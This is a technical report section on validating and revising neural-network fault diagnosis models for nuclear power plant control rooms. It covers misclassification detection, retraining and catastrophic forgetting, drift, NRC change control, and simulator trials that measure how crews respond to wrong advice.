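Training the diagnosis network once for every example takes a lot of computing. Kim and Bartlett (1995), in *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems*, gave the error-estimating network both the diagnosis network's inputs and its output. Kim and Bartlett (1996), in *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation*, applied this to 33 simulated scenarios covering 25 kinds of event at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with different severities and added noise. They report more accurate error estimates than earlier methods, with much less computing.

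The main difficulty today is that an accurate model makes few errors to learn from. In the running example, the five rounds of cross-validation would provide about 82 first-stage errors for the GRU, but about 75 of them come from the one round in which training went badly, so a second network would mostly learn the weaknesses of that round's model. The LSTM would provide only about 17 errors. The consistency check needs no examples of errors for training, although Kim and colleagues used some to set its thresholds.

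### Uncertainty scores and the softmax baseline

Most recent methods give each diagnosis a confidence score and flag those with low scores. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the same input through the network many times with different units switched off at random, and takes widely varying outputs as a sign of uncertainty. *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift* (2024) tested this method on a network that predicts where deposits on nuclear fuel will shift the power in a reactor core. It marked 63.5% of the wrong predictions as uncertain, along with 5.3% of the correct ones.

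At those rates, the method would be less useful for a model that is usually right. In 1,000 diagnoses with 20 errors, it would flag about 13 of the errors and miss the other seven. It would also flag about 52 correct diagnoses, so four out of five flags would be false.

The AUROC is a common way to compare scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means that the score is no better than chance at telling them apart. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) combines it with a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the diagnoses left after setting aside the least confident ones. The curve is more useful to a plant because it shows how many diagnoses operators would lose for each reduction in errors.

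New methods have to beat a simple baseline, the highest softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that no published method it tested beat this baseline across a realistic range of failures in image classification. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, much as Kim and Bartlett did, was one of the methods that did not carry over to new conditions. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar result on medical images. It also found that neither good calibration nor skill at detecting unknown inputs reliably indicates that a score will catch misclassifications, so a validator has to test misclassification detection separately.

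Results from late 2026 are mixed. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a measure of how far an image lay from familiar ones made error detection worse than using confidence alone. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, argue that most distance measures do not help because they repeat information already in the softmax probability. They propose measuring only the variation that the probability leaves out. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) is more encouraging for the Iowa approach. The vision models it examines failed on about 35% of image pairs, and on 12% and 27% of the pairs they were most confident about. A small separate network that read one model's internal features predicted that model's failures better than the model's own confidence did.

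All of this work except the reactor core study concerns images, so it cannot show which method would work best on plant signals. But it suggests a comparison that Kim and colleagues do not report, which is to count the errors among the 13 LSTM test runs with the lowest first-stage probabilities. If those runs also included 13 errors, the consistency check would be no better at finding errors than the probability the model already produces. The original test has too few errors for a precise comparison. Measuring the share of errors caught to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 errors, or some 12,000 new runs at the LSTM's error rate.

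## Revising the model after errors

Once a reviewer has found the cause of a misdiagnosis, the developer has to decide whether to change the model, change something around it, or leave both alone. Changing the model takes a lot of work. Retraining alters a network's weights, so the old version's test results no longer apply, and the new version may make errors that the old one did not.

### The revision loop

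Getting from a reviewed error to a new version in the control room takes eight steps:

1. Choose a remedy that fits the cause. If the error is dangerous, restrict the model's use in the meantime.
2. Change the data, the model or the software around it, and record the reason.
3. Retrain if the remedy requires it, several times from different random starting weights.
4. Repeat every test, including those on unlisted events, faulty sensors and recorded plant data.
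5. Compare the new version with the old one, run by run.
6. Ask someone outside the development team to approve or reject the new version against criteria fixed beforehand.
7. Release it under a new version number and tell the crews what has changed.
8. Keep the old version ready to reinstall.

In the running example, a version of the model includes the network's weights, the list of signals, their scaling, the 20 components and the thresholds of the consistency check. Retraining shifts the network's scores, so the developer has to set these thresholds again, along with any OpenMax curves and calibration divisor. Mixing parts of two versions would produce an untested model.

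The old version of the model is a safe fallback only while the plant stays the same. If engineers have since replaced a pump or renamed a signal, switching the display off may be safer than reinstalling the old model.

### Collecting errors and their labels

Staff find model errors in tests, operator training, shadow running and plant events. Labels are most reliable in tests and training, where a script or an instructor has set the fault. Training also shows how the model performs while a crew is acting on the plant, and none of the runs in the running example include crew actions. But instructors tend to repeat a limited set of scenarios, so ten errors in training may be ten instances of the same error. In shadow running and plant events, staff have to work out the label afterwards, and their first answer may change during the investigation.

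A plant could also let operators mark a diagnosis as wrong and enter the right one, but many of these corrections could be wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 10 are wrong. The operators correct nine of the 10 and mistakenly overrule 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. About 20 of their 29 corrections are then wrong. Operators may also name a symptom instead of the cause, or accept a wrong diagnosis, which will then look correct in the plant's records. The plant should therefore investigate each correction and use only the result of the investigation as a training label.

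Operators' comments are a safer guide to improving the display. In *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022) worked on waterbox fouling at the Salem plant and designed a feedback process in which users' reactions to the model's output lead to changes in its explanations and screens.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

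| Problem | Remedy | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training runs of this kind | Simulate more runs around the failure, both of the true event and of the event the model confused it with | Test on runs from the same region that the developer kept out of training |
| Wrong label | Correct the label in every run that the same script produced | Score both versions again with the corrected labels |
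| Useful evidence missing from the input | Add the signal, or stop the compression step from discarding it | Make sure the plant records the signal, and test what happens when its sensor fails |
| Diagnosis that contradicts the state of the plant | Add a conventional rule that blocks it | Count the correct diagnoses that the rule would block |
| Two events that look alike at first | Wait longer before giving a diagnosis | Make sure the crew still has enough time |
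| Serious errors that persist | Remove the event from the approved scope | Make sure crews can diagnose it in time without the model |

In the running example, the model diagnosed a tube leak as a charging water fault. If the compression step discarded the radiation readings, the developer can feed them to the network separately. More simulations would not help, because the new runs would go through the same compression. If instead the radiation monitors take more than a minute to respond, the developer needs longer recordings to train the model, and the model has to wait for the readings before making a diagnosis, which leaves the crew less time to act.

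A blocking rule might suit the makeup water fault that the model diagnosed as a circulating water fault. A conventional program could withhold a diagnosis of a circulating water fault when the circulating water pumps, their flow and the condenser vacuum are all normal. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that such limits may allow a plant to rely on the wider system instead of the AI component. But the rule also depends on sensors, and a stuck reading could make it block a correct diagnosis, so the display should show when the rule has blocked one.

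If the developer removes an event from the approved scope, the network should still keep a class for it. Without that class, the network would misclassify the event as a different one. The display can show "no diagnosis" whenever the network outputs the removed event's class.

Retraining is the wrong remedy for errors the network did not cause. A frozen data link needs repair, and a drifting sensor needs recalibration. If a label is wrong only in the test data, the developer can correct it and rescore the model. Retraining also fails when two events produce the same readings within the time allowed for diagnosis, because it can only move errors from one event to the other. An isolated, harmless error may not justify a new version. The developer can list it as a known limitation, and instructors can teach crews about it.

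### How retraining can damage other diagnoses

A neural network uses many of the same weights to recognise different events. If a developer continues training on new examples alone, the algorithm adjusts these shared weights to fit them, and there are no old examples to show that earlier diagnoses are getting worse. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy on earlier events catastrophic forgetting.

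Roy, Talukder and Alam (2026), in *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems*, measured this on a network that detects cyberattacks. Their data came from a test rig with a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment plant. They trained the network on attacks on each system in turn. Its F1 score for the boiler was 1.000 at first and 0.821 after the other two systems. They also tried several methods to prevent the loss, with these final scores:

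| Training method | Boiler (first) | Turbine (second) | Water treatment (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.821 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights | 0.814 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Synaptic intelligence, which estimates importance during training | 0.987 | 0.936 | 0.795 |
| Replay, which mixes in 500 stored examples from each earlier system | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
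| Replay with elastic weight consolidation | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.962 |
| All three systems at once | 0.711 | 0.826 | 0.822 |

Replay largely prevented forgetting. Synaptic intelligence preserved the boiler score, but the network then learned the last system poorly. The combined method lost nothing on earlier systems in this training, but its average loss over three trainings with different random starts was 0.035. A developer should therefore not judge forgetting from a single training.

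The scores may be too high, because the normal examples came from different recordings than the attacks and the network could have learned to tell the recordings apart. The results also may not carry over to the GRUs and LSTMs of the running example, because this was a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses.

Training on all the data at once gave the worst average, which Roy and colleagues attribute to the turbine's signals changing about 100 times as often as the water treatment plant's. *ProDER* (2025), which predicts faults in power grids, found the opposite. In one test, training on all the data at once gave an accuracy of 0.658, compared with 0.161 for training on each new batch alone. When new fault types arrived one at a time over nine rounds, accuracy from training on new data alone fell to 0.083.

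Nuclear researchers have also tried adding accidents to a diagnosis model one at a time. *A Time-Frequency Fusion Fault Diagnosis Framework for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) uses simulated accidents in a pressurized water reactor with three primary loops. It adds one type of fault in each of five stages, from as few as one training example, and keeps a small store of old examples. Accuracy averaged 91.36% over the five stages. Accuracy after the last stage, which matters most to a plant, was probably lower because the early stages have fewer faults to tell apart.

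Such methods are mainly used to avoid retraining on all the data. The running example's compressed data set is small, so retraining on all the old and new runs together is the sensible default there. The developer can still check whether retraining worsens the diagnosis of any event.

Even full retraining can introduce new errors if the developer adds only cases like those the model misdiagnosed. Suppose the training data contain 30 tube leaks and 30 charging faults that look almost the same, so the network gives each event a probability of about 50%. After the model misdiagnoses some of these tube leaks, the developer adds 90 more like them. Tube leaks now make up 120 of the 150 ambiguous runs, so the network learns to give them a probability of 80%. The old errors disappear, but the model now misdiagnoses the ambiguous charging faults. The developer should add runs of both events over the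 same range, using the same simulator version and starting states so that the network can't learn to tell the events apart by differences in the simulator setup.

### Why test runs wear out

Once a held-out test has guided a revision, its results are biased, even if none of its runs were used for training. Suppose a developer builds 20 candidate versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,978 runs. Each would make about 20 errors on average. If their errors were independent, the best version would make only about 12 by luck, and the developer would report an error rate of 0.6% for a model no better than the others. Real versions tend to fail on the same runs, so the effect would usually be smaller, but the chosen version would still look better than it is.

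The developer needs a permanent regression set and a supply of fresh sealed runs. The regression set contains runs that earlier versions misdiagnosed or nearly misdiagnosed, ordinary runs of each sub-procedure, and runs with unlisted events or sensor faults. It shows whether an old error has come back. It cannot give an error rate, because the developer knows the runs and many are unusually hard, so the sealed runs are needed for that. For each failure, the developer should simulate several similar runs, train on some and put the rest in the regression set. If the failed run itself was used for training, a correct diagnosis of it may only mean that the network memorised it.

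As in the original acceptance test, someone other than the developer generates the sealed runs and withholds them until a candidate version is finished. Afterwards the runs can go into the regression set or the training data, but the next version needs new ones. At 915 runs per sub-procedure, the number in the earlier acceptance criteria, a new set for all 34 sub-procedures would take about three weeks on one simulator, which is a good reason to combine several corrections in one release. For a dangerous error, removing the affected event from the approved scope is quicker than releasing a corrected version.

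The developer should also record failed attempts, because a version with a 20% chance of passing each sealed test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

### Comparing two versions on the same runs

Testing both versions on the same runs shows which errors the revision corrected and which it introduced. In this invented example, the old version makes 30 errors in 2,000 runs and the new one makes 16:

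| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,964 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 26 runs on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the two versions were equally good, each of these runs would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6, in either direction, is

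*p* = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,6)] / 2²⁶ = 2 × 313,912 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.009

Here C(26,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 26. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, provided the runs are independent. If the 20 corrected errors were four groups of five nearly identical runs, and the six new errors were all different, the fair comparison would be 4 corrected to 6 new, which shows no improvement. The *p*-value also means little if the developer used these runs to guide the revision, because correcting those 20 errors was the aim.

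McNemar's test does not account for the consequences of errors. Suppose the 20 corrected errors were healthy plants diagnosed with a charging fault, and the six new ones are tube leaks labelled as normal. With the penalties from the earlier illustration, the revision removes a penalty of 20 and adds 600. Tube leaks were a fifth as common as normal cases in that illustration, so if the test had equal numbers of both, adjusting for frequency would reduce the added penalty to 120, which is still more than the 20 removed. Reviewers therefore need to assess the consequences of each new error before anyone approves the release.

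Retraining the old version on unchanged data with new random initial weights also helps the developer judge whether the remedy worked. If that alone corrects about 20 errors and introduces a few, the developer cannot credit the improvement to the remedy.

### Drift and learning in service

A model can also become less accurate even if its weights don't change. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the original data no longer represent the data in operation, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the underlying phenomena. At Salem, Agarwal and colleagues found that a motor temperature was higher in summer than in winter, so a model trained only on winter data would experience data drift every summer. Replacing a pump could cause model drift if a flow that indicated a fault in the old pump is normal for the new one.

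Researchers often use the term "concept drift" for a change in the link between signals and faults. The survey *Incremental learning enabled fault diagnosis of dynamic systems* (2025) lists concept drift and catastrophic forgetting as major challenges.

The three regulators recommend considering automated monitoring for both kinds of drift. For a diagnosis model, the plant could track how far healthy signals have moved from their range in the training data, how often the model returns no diagnosis, and how often its diagnosis differs from the confirmed event. Agarwal and colleagues planned to study a similar check that compares current data with the training data to find conditions outside the model's scope.

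Retraining should not start automatically when the monitor detects drift. A slow leak or a failing sensor can change the signals in the same way as a new season, and a network retrained on those data as healthy examples could learn to treat the fault as normal. The regulators also warn that retraining can cause overfitting or introduce new biases, so the choice of data and tests needs care.

A frozen model gives the same output for the same input until the next release, so its test results remain valid for that version, though drift can make them less relevant to the plant. A model that learns in service becomes a new version with every update. The regulators note that earlier evidence of such a model's performance can quickly become obsolete. The model might also behave differently from the version crews trained on.

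### Change control and 10 CFR 50.59

Plants already have formal procedures for approving changes to equipment and software. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.59 sets the criteria for deciding whether a plant needs the NRC's approval before making a change. The NEI, the US nuclear industry's association, publishes guidance on this regulation in NEI 96-07. It covers light water reactors in operation, which include pressurized water reactors. The NRC's own guide is Regulatory Guide 1.187, and its Revision 3 is dated June 2021.

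Changes that need prior approval include those that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of certain equipment malfunctions. A plant also needs approval to depart from certain methods of evaluation in its final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and justifies its safety.

Whether a new version of a diagnosis model needs prior approval depends largely on what the plant's safety analysis assumes. If the analysis assumes that crews diagnose events without help, a new version of an advisory model will probably not need prior approval, though the plant should record its reasoning. If the plant has claimed faster responses because of the model, a version that misses more tube leaks could undermine the analysis.

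In June 2026, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261 (NRC, 2026), which accepts a risk-based alternative to the 50.59 criteria. The guide applies to plants licensed under a method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, so existing pressurized water reactors cannot use it.

In July, the NRC proposed changing 50.59. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let plants use calculated risk to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Plants would estimate how a change affects the frequency of core damage and large early releases of radioactive material, and maintain safety margins and layers of protection. The NRC has drafted Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.187 to explain the method. A second proposal would let plants change some methods of safety analysis without prior approval if the NRC has approved their programme for checking such methods. It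 would rarely apply to a diagnosis model, which is not normally one of those methods.

The risk calculation would be difficult to do for a diagnosis model. The plant's risk model would have to cover the change fully, including how the AI's advice affects operators' errors. But the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that there was no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. A plant could still argue its case with engineering judgement, which the proposal continues to allow.

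*A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

These rules do not govern plants outside the United States, but the three regulators refer more generally in their joint paper to a change control and notification process agreed in advance. In the running example, the plant could propose treating retraining on more runs of the 34 listed sub-procedures as a routine change if the new version passes every test. Adding an event or input signal, or changing the network design, would then need a new review.

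## Testing the model together with operators

A diagnosis model can be right more often than a crew and still not improve the crew's diagnoses. The operators make the final choice, and the model's advice may lead them to search less, check less or spend time doubting a correct answer. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports researchers' argument that organisations must evaluate an algorithm and its users together, and see how people respond when the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly. For a diagnosis model, this means putting crews in a simulator and sometimes giving them wrong advice.

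### How advice can mislead a crew

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it adequately. A crew may follow a wrong diagnosis even when other readings contradict it, or overlook a fault because the model labelled the plant normal.

Operators can trust a model too much or too little. Those who trust it too little ignore correct advice and lose the time it could have saved. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes both problems as miscalibrated trust. A questionnaire that finds high trust in a model therefore doesn't show that the model deserves it.

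Operators can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. Such a loss may do no visible harm until the automation fails, so a trial in which the model's advice is always correct could miss it.

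### The break-even error rate

Suppose, as an illustration, that crews without a model choose the wrong procedure in 2% of events. With the model, they err in 0.5% of events when it is right and in 50% when it is wrong. If the model is wrong in a share *m* of events, the crews' error rate is

(1 − *m*) × 0.5% + *m* × 50%

Without a model, the crews' error rate is about 2%. A model that is 99% accurate lowers it to about 1%, but one that is 95% accurate raises it to about 3%.

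The break-even point is the model error rate at which the aid makes no difference. If *u* is the crews' error rate without the model, *r* their rate when it is right and *w* their rate when it is wrong, then

*m* = (*u* − *r*) / (*w* − *r*) = (2 − 0.5) / (50 − 0.5) ≈ 3.0%

The result depends heavily on how often crews catch the model's errors:

| Crews' error rate when the model is wrong | Break-even error rate of the model |
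|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% |
| 25% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.5% |

Better checking by crews can make up for a weaker model, but crews may also check less as the model improves. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and misleads half the crews when it is wrong, the crews' error rate from following it is 1%. If the developer halves the model's error rate but crews stop checking altogether, their error rate is still 1%.

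In the simulated test, the running example's networks had error rates below this break-even point, at 0.81% for the LSTM and 1.67% for the GRU. However, a model that cannot abstain would misdiagnose every unlisted event. With the illustrative figures above, the LSTM's error rate would pass the break-even point if more than about 2.2% of real events were unlisted, and the true share could easily be higher.

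Abstaining helps if it removes enough wrong advice. Suppose a model that is wrong 5% of the time withholds four-fifths of its wrong diagnoses and a tenth of its right ones. It then gives a right diagnosis in 85.5% of events, a wrong one in 1% and none in 13.5%. If crews err in 2% of the events without a diagnosis, their overall error rate is about 1.2%, compared with 3% when the model always gives one. The events without a diagnosis are probably harder than average, but even if crews err in 5% of them, the overall rate is only 1.6%.

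### Experiments on nuclear decision aids

Several experiments have found that aids improve diagnosis. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at Halden with DISKET, a Japanese expert system, on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized water reactor. Operators diagnosed faults better with DISKET but searched more narrowly than operators without it. A narrow search saves time when the advice is right but gives operators fewer chances to notice when it is wrong.

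*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee, 1994) compared an aided group with a control group on a simulated nuclear plant. The aided group did better on multiple failures and on faults it had not practised. *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* comes closest to the task in the running example. Its expert system suggested which abnormal procedures were likely to apply, which made diagnosis easier and reduced errors. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how crews respond to wrong advice.

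The most relevant nuclear evidence on wrong information comes from computerised procedure systems, which check whether the plant meets the condition for each step and then show a green tick or a red cross. *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 pilot study that included failures of this automatic check. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) reports that the participants noticed false crosses but not false ticks.

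The difference makes sense, because a false cross interrupts the crew's work and gives them a reason to check, whereas they can carry on after a false tick. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is more like a false tick.

The participants in that study were unlicensed operators at a training centre. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's written rules and training required. Bye gives no participant numbers for either study and refers to only one crew in the follow-up. The contrast suggests that training can reduce automation bias, but it is not enough to estimate an error rate for the break-even calculation.

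*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* reports an experiment outside the nuclear industry that compared the effects of wrong and missing advice. Participants ran a simulated environmental control process, either without an aid or with one that worked perfectly for several trials and then disappeared or gave a wrong answer. The aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate while it was correct, but accuracy fell far more when it was wrong than when it was missing. This supports the assumption that a confident wrong diagnosis is worse than none, though the size of the effect may differ for licensed crews.

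Idaho National Laboratory's tests have focused more on displays than on diagnostic accuracy. *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI* (2017) describes a trial in which two licensed three-person crews used a prototype aid for the system that controls the volume and chemistry of the primary water. The trial produced useful design suggestions, but two crews are too few to measure how often an aid misleads operators.

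For its maintenance model, the laboratory surveyed 32 people at a 2023 conference. Twenty-seven agreed that the display gave them enough information to trust the recommendation. Only seven said they would trust the model over their own contrary conclusion, while nine would not and 16 were neutral. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents probably did not include the intended users. People may also act differently in an event than they say they would in a survey.

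The same report proposed an experiment with 12 maintenance scenarios, some with the model's recommendation and some without. The main measure was participants' confidence in their decisions, but wrong advice can also raise confidence, so accuracy should be the main measure. A year later, *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) stated that whether the diagnosis helps people decide "remains an empirical question".

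In South Korea, the UNIST group behind the running example has designed a new display for diagnosis models. Cho and Lee (2026) describe it in detail in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, but they have not tested it with operators. They plan to connect it to a simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and accuracy.

### Designing a simulator trial

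The participants should be licensed crews with their normal size and roles, because how operators check the model's diagnosis depends on how they divide the work. Students or single operators can help find display problems, but their error rates may be very different from those of full crews.

Crews also differ in how well they think together. In a Halden study that Bye describes, crews with better ratings for this tended to diagnose a complex scenario faster (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time), but in a typical scenario there was almost no correlation (0.01). If one group of crews used the model and another did not, a difference in teamwork could look like an effect of the model. It is better for every crew to work both with and without the model.

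The aided scenarios should cover four kinds of model output:

| Model output | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A tube leak diagnosed as a tube leak | Whether the crew is faster or more accurate than without the model |
| Wrong with high confidence | A tube leak diagnosed as a charging water fault | Whether the crew rejects the advice, and how soon |
| Late | A correct diagnosis after four minutes | Whether the crew waits for the model instead of searching |
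| Abstaining | No diagnosis for a lost power supply | Whether the crew can still find the procedure quickly |

The trial team can replay the model's recorded outputs so that each crew receives the same advice at the same point in the scenario. The wrong diagnoses shown to crews should be errors the model actually made. If the team invented them at random, many would be implausible and crews would reject them too easily.

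Wrong advice also has to be rare, or crews will start to expect it. Each crew could do 12 scenarios, four without the model and eight with it. In the aided scenarios, the model might be right five times, wrong once, late once and silent once, with the wrong diagnosis coming after at least four right ones. Even then, the model would be wrong in one of the eight aided scenarios, far more often than a good model in service, so the trial could underestimate how much crews would rely on the model after a year of correct advice.

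Crews learn during a trial, so half should start with the model and half without it. No crew should see the same fault twice. If two faults are similarly difficult, half the crews can get wrong advice from the model on the first and work without it on the second, and the other half can do the reverse. The team should also ask crews not to discuss the scenarios with colleagues who haven't taken part yet.

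The main measures are:

- **Diagnosis accuracy:** the procedure the crew opens first, and the one it finally follows.
- **Time:** how long the crew takes from the first alarm to opening the correct procedure, including cases in which it never does.
- **Recovery from wrong advice:** whether the crew rejects the diagnosis, how long that takes, and whether it has already taken a harmful action.
- **Workload:** ratings on a standard questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors.
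- **Situation awareness:** answers to questions about the plant during short pauses, with the displays hidden.

Recovery counts only if the crew still has time to carry out the right procedure.

The crew's final choice of procedure doesn't by itself show whether the AI's advice changed their minds. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants gave their own assessment, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. A control room trial could do the same and count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. But answering first makes people think before they see the advice, which may itself reduce automation bias. The team should therefore use this method in separate scenarios, unless the plant intends to require operators to answer first in service.

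### How many crews a trial needs

Trials with crews can hardly measure small error rates directly. A trial would need about 2,300 independent scenarios with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. The number rises further if each crew runs several scenarios, because those are not fully independent.

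Crews' response to wrong advice is easier to measure because the error rate may be much higher. If five of ten crews follow a wrong diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 19% to 81%. If the other two rates from the illustration stay fixed, the break-even point could be anywhere from 1.9% to 8.2%. If 20 of 40 crews follow it, the range for the break-even point narrows to 2.3% to 4.5%.

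A trial with forty crews would be very large. According to NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, one licensed crew took part in studies at Halden's simulator laboratory in 2022 and seven did in 2023. If all seven had rejected a wrong diagnosis, the upper bound on the rate at which crews follow one would still have been 35%. Plants could test more crews by adding scenarios to their regular simulator training and pooling the results, provided they used the same display and similar rules.

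A crew that has caught one wrong diagnosis will probably check later ones more carefully, so its response to the first is the best evidence of how it would behave in the plant. Giving each crew ten wrong diagnoses would therefore not solve the problem.

The rates of 2% and 0.5% are too low for such a trial to measure. The plant would have to estimate them using human reliability analysis, a method for predicting how often people make errors in given tasks, and try a range of plausible values. Difficult scenarios can show whether the model helps, but operators will make errors more often in them than in ordinary events.

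### Displaying confidence, alternatives and explanations

Cho and Lee's display shows the most likely procedure in a yellow panel. Operators can select the panel to see other candidates with their confidence levels. Separate panels show the time left before a reactor trip, the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis, and whether the plant meets each of the procedure's entry conditions. A warning appears if the software detects a possible sensor fault.

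The live entry conditions are probably the most useful part of this design for catching errors. The alternative diagnoses are less prominent, and a busy crew may never open the list. A trial could compare this design with one that always shows the two leading candidates and the readings that would distinguish them. If the candidates are a tube leak and a charging water fault, for example, the screen should show radiation in the secondary loop.

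A confidence figure helps operators only if it falls when the model is likely to be wrong. Walker and colleagues tested models that predicted the temperature of a pump motor. A random forest's 95% confidence intervals contained the true temperature 43% of the time for points near the training data, but only 4% of the time for the most distant points. The team recommends also showing operators how far the current data are from the training data. For a diagnosis model, a warning such as "unlike the training data" may be more useful than another percentage.

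Explanations can improve performance without helping people judge when to rely on the model. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI of high, medium or low accuracy. They performed better and trusted the AI more when it explained its recommendations. The AI's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust, although with about ten people at each accuracy level, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

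*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested explanations with 85 doctors and medical students, who each analysed 80 images. Written explanations made participants rely too much on the AI, but combining them with a map of the important parts of the image worked best. Explanations harmed performance when their quality did not match that of the advice, for example when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors. In a control room, a wrong diagnosis with a high-quality explanation is more dangerous, and the UNIST filter could produce this mismatch.

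Relevance scores could instead be used to warn operators about unreliable diagnoses. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee feed the scores into a second classifier that rates how trustworthy each diagnosis is. Operators would not have to interpret the scores themselves, but they could become falsely confident if the second classifier rates a wrong diagnosis as trustworthy.

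None of these experiments shows that a particular explanation helps licensed nuclear crews reject wrong diagnoses. A developer therefore has to test the display with wrong diagnoses and compare it with a simpler version that shows only the diagnosis and its entry conditions.

### Integrated system validation

In NUREG-0711, its guide for reviewing human factors programmes, the NRC describes a final test called integrated system validation. The test checks whether the crew, procedures, displays and equipment work together well enough for safe operation. It has five main steps:

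1. Choose scenarios that cover normal operation, equipment failures, accidents and difficult human tasks.
2. Set measures and acceptance criteria before the test.
3. Have trained crews who represent the plant's staff run the scenarios on a realistic simulator.
4. Measure the plant's condition, the crew's performance, situation awareness and workload.
5. Record any problems, correct the important ones and test the corrections.

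The finished control room at Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor, was evaluated in this way in 2019, before nuclear operation began. The evaluation treated trained operators and the operating manual as parts of the control room system (Leitner and Miller, 2022, *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*).

Validation of a diagnosis model must include scenarios with wrong, late or missing advice, since an ordinary set of plant faults may produce only correct diagnoses. One acceptance criterion could be that every crew rejects the wrong diagnosis before taking any action that makes the event worse. Passing would show that the whole system performed acceptably in those scenarios, but not that the model improved on the old control room. Showing improvement requires comparing crews that use the model with unaided crews, preferably while the design is still easy to change.

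Checking a display against guidelines can't replace these tests. The NRC acknowledges that much of the basis for its human factors guidance comes from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from nuclear experiments.

The results also apply only to the functions that crews tested. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* counts recommending a response as a higher level of automation than only reporting a situation. A module that suggests actions, such as the one KAERI plans, would need new trials if a plant added it later.

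### Training operators to recognise model failure

Operators learn to trust their instruments because these are usually reliable and their failures are usually easy to spot. A network's errors can be much harder to notice. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that training may need to cover how to identify AI failures, intervene and bring the AI back into service.

Crews need to know which events and plant states a diagnosis model covers and what its confidence figure means. They should learn to recognize reasons to stop relying on it: entry conditions that do not match, a diagnosis that keeps changing, a suspect sensor, or new alarms that the named fault would not cause. They also need to know that the model can be wrong even when none of these signs is present.

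Simulator practice should include failures that are hard to notice. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists misleading support, bad sensor inputs and automation working outside its design limits among the ways automation can fail. An instructor could combine the last two by feeding the model readings from a drifting sensor while the plant is at low power. Afterwards, the crew should compare the model's displays with the instrument readings.

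Bye suggests mixing good and bad advice at random to keep operators active, which he calls a "wild idea". This would be hard to justify in a working control room, where the bad advice could cause an accident, but it is a sensible exercise in a simulator.

Training also has to cover who checks the advice. Bye reports that in a Halden study, the shift technical adviser was supposed to give independent advice but ended up working as another member of the team. Advisers seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room. An operator who searches independently while others check the model's advice may also need to work apart from them.

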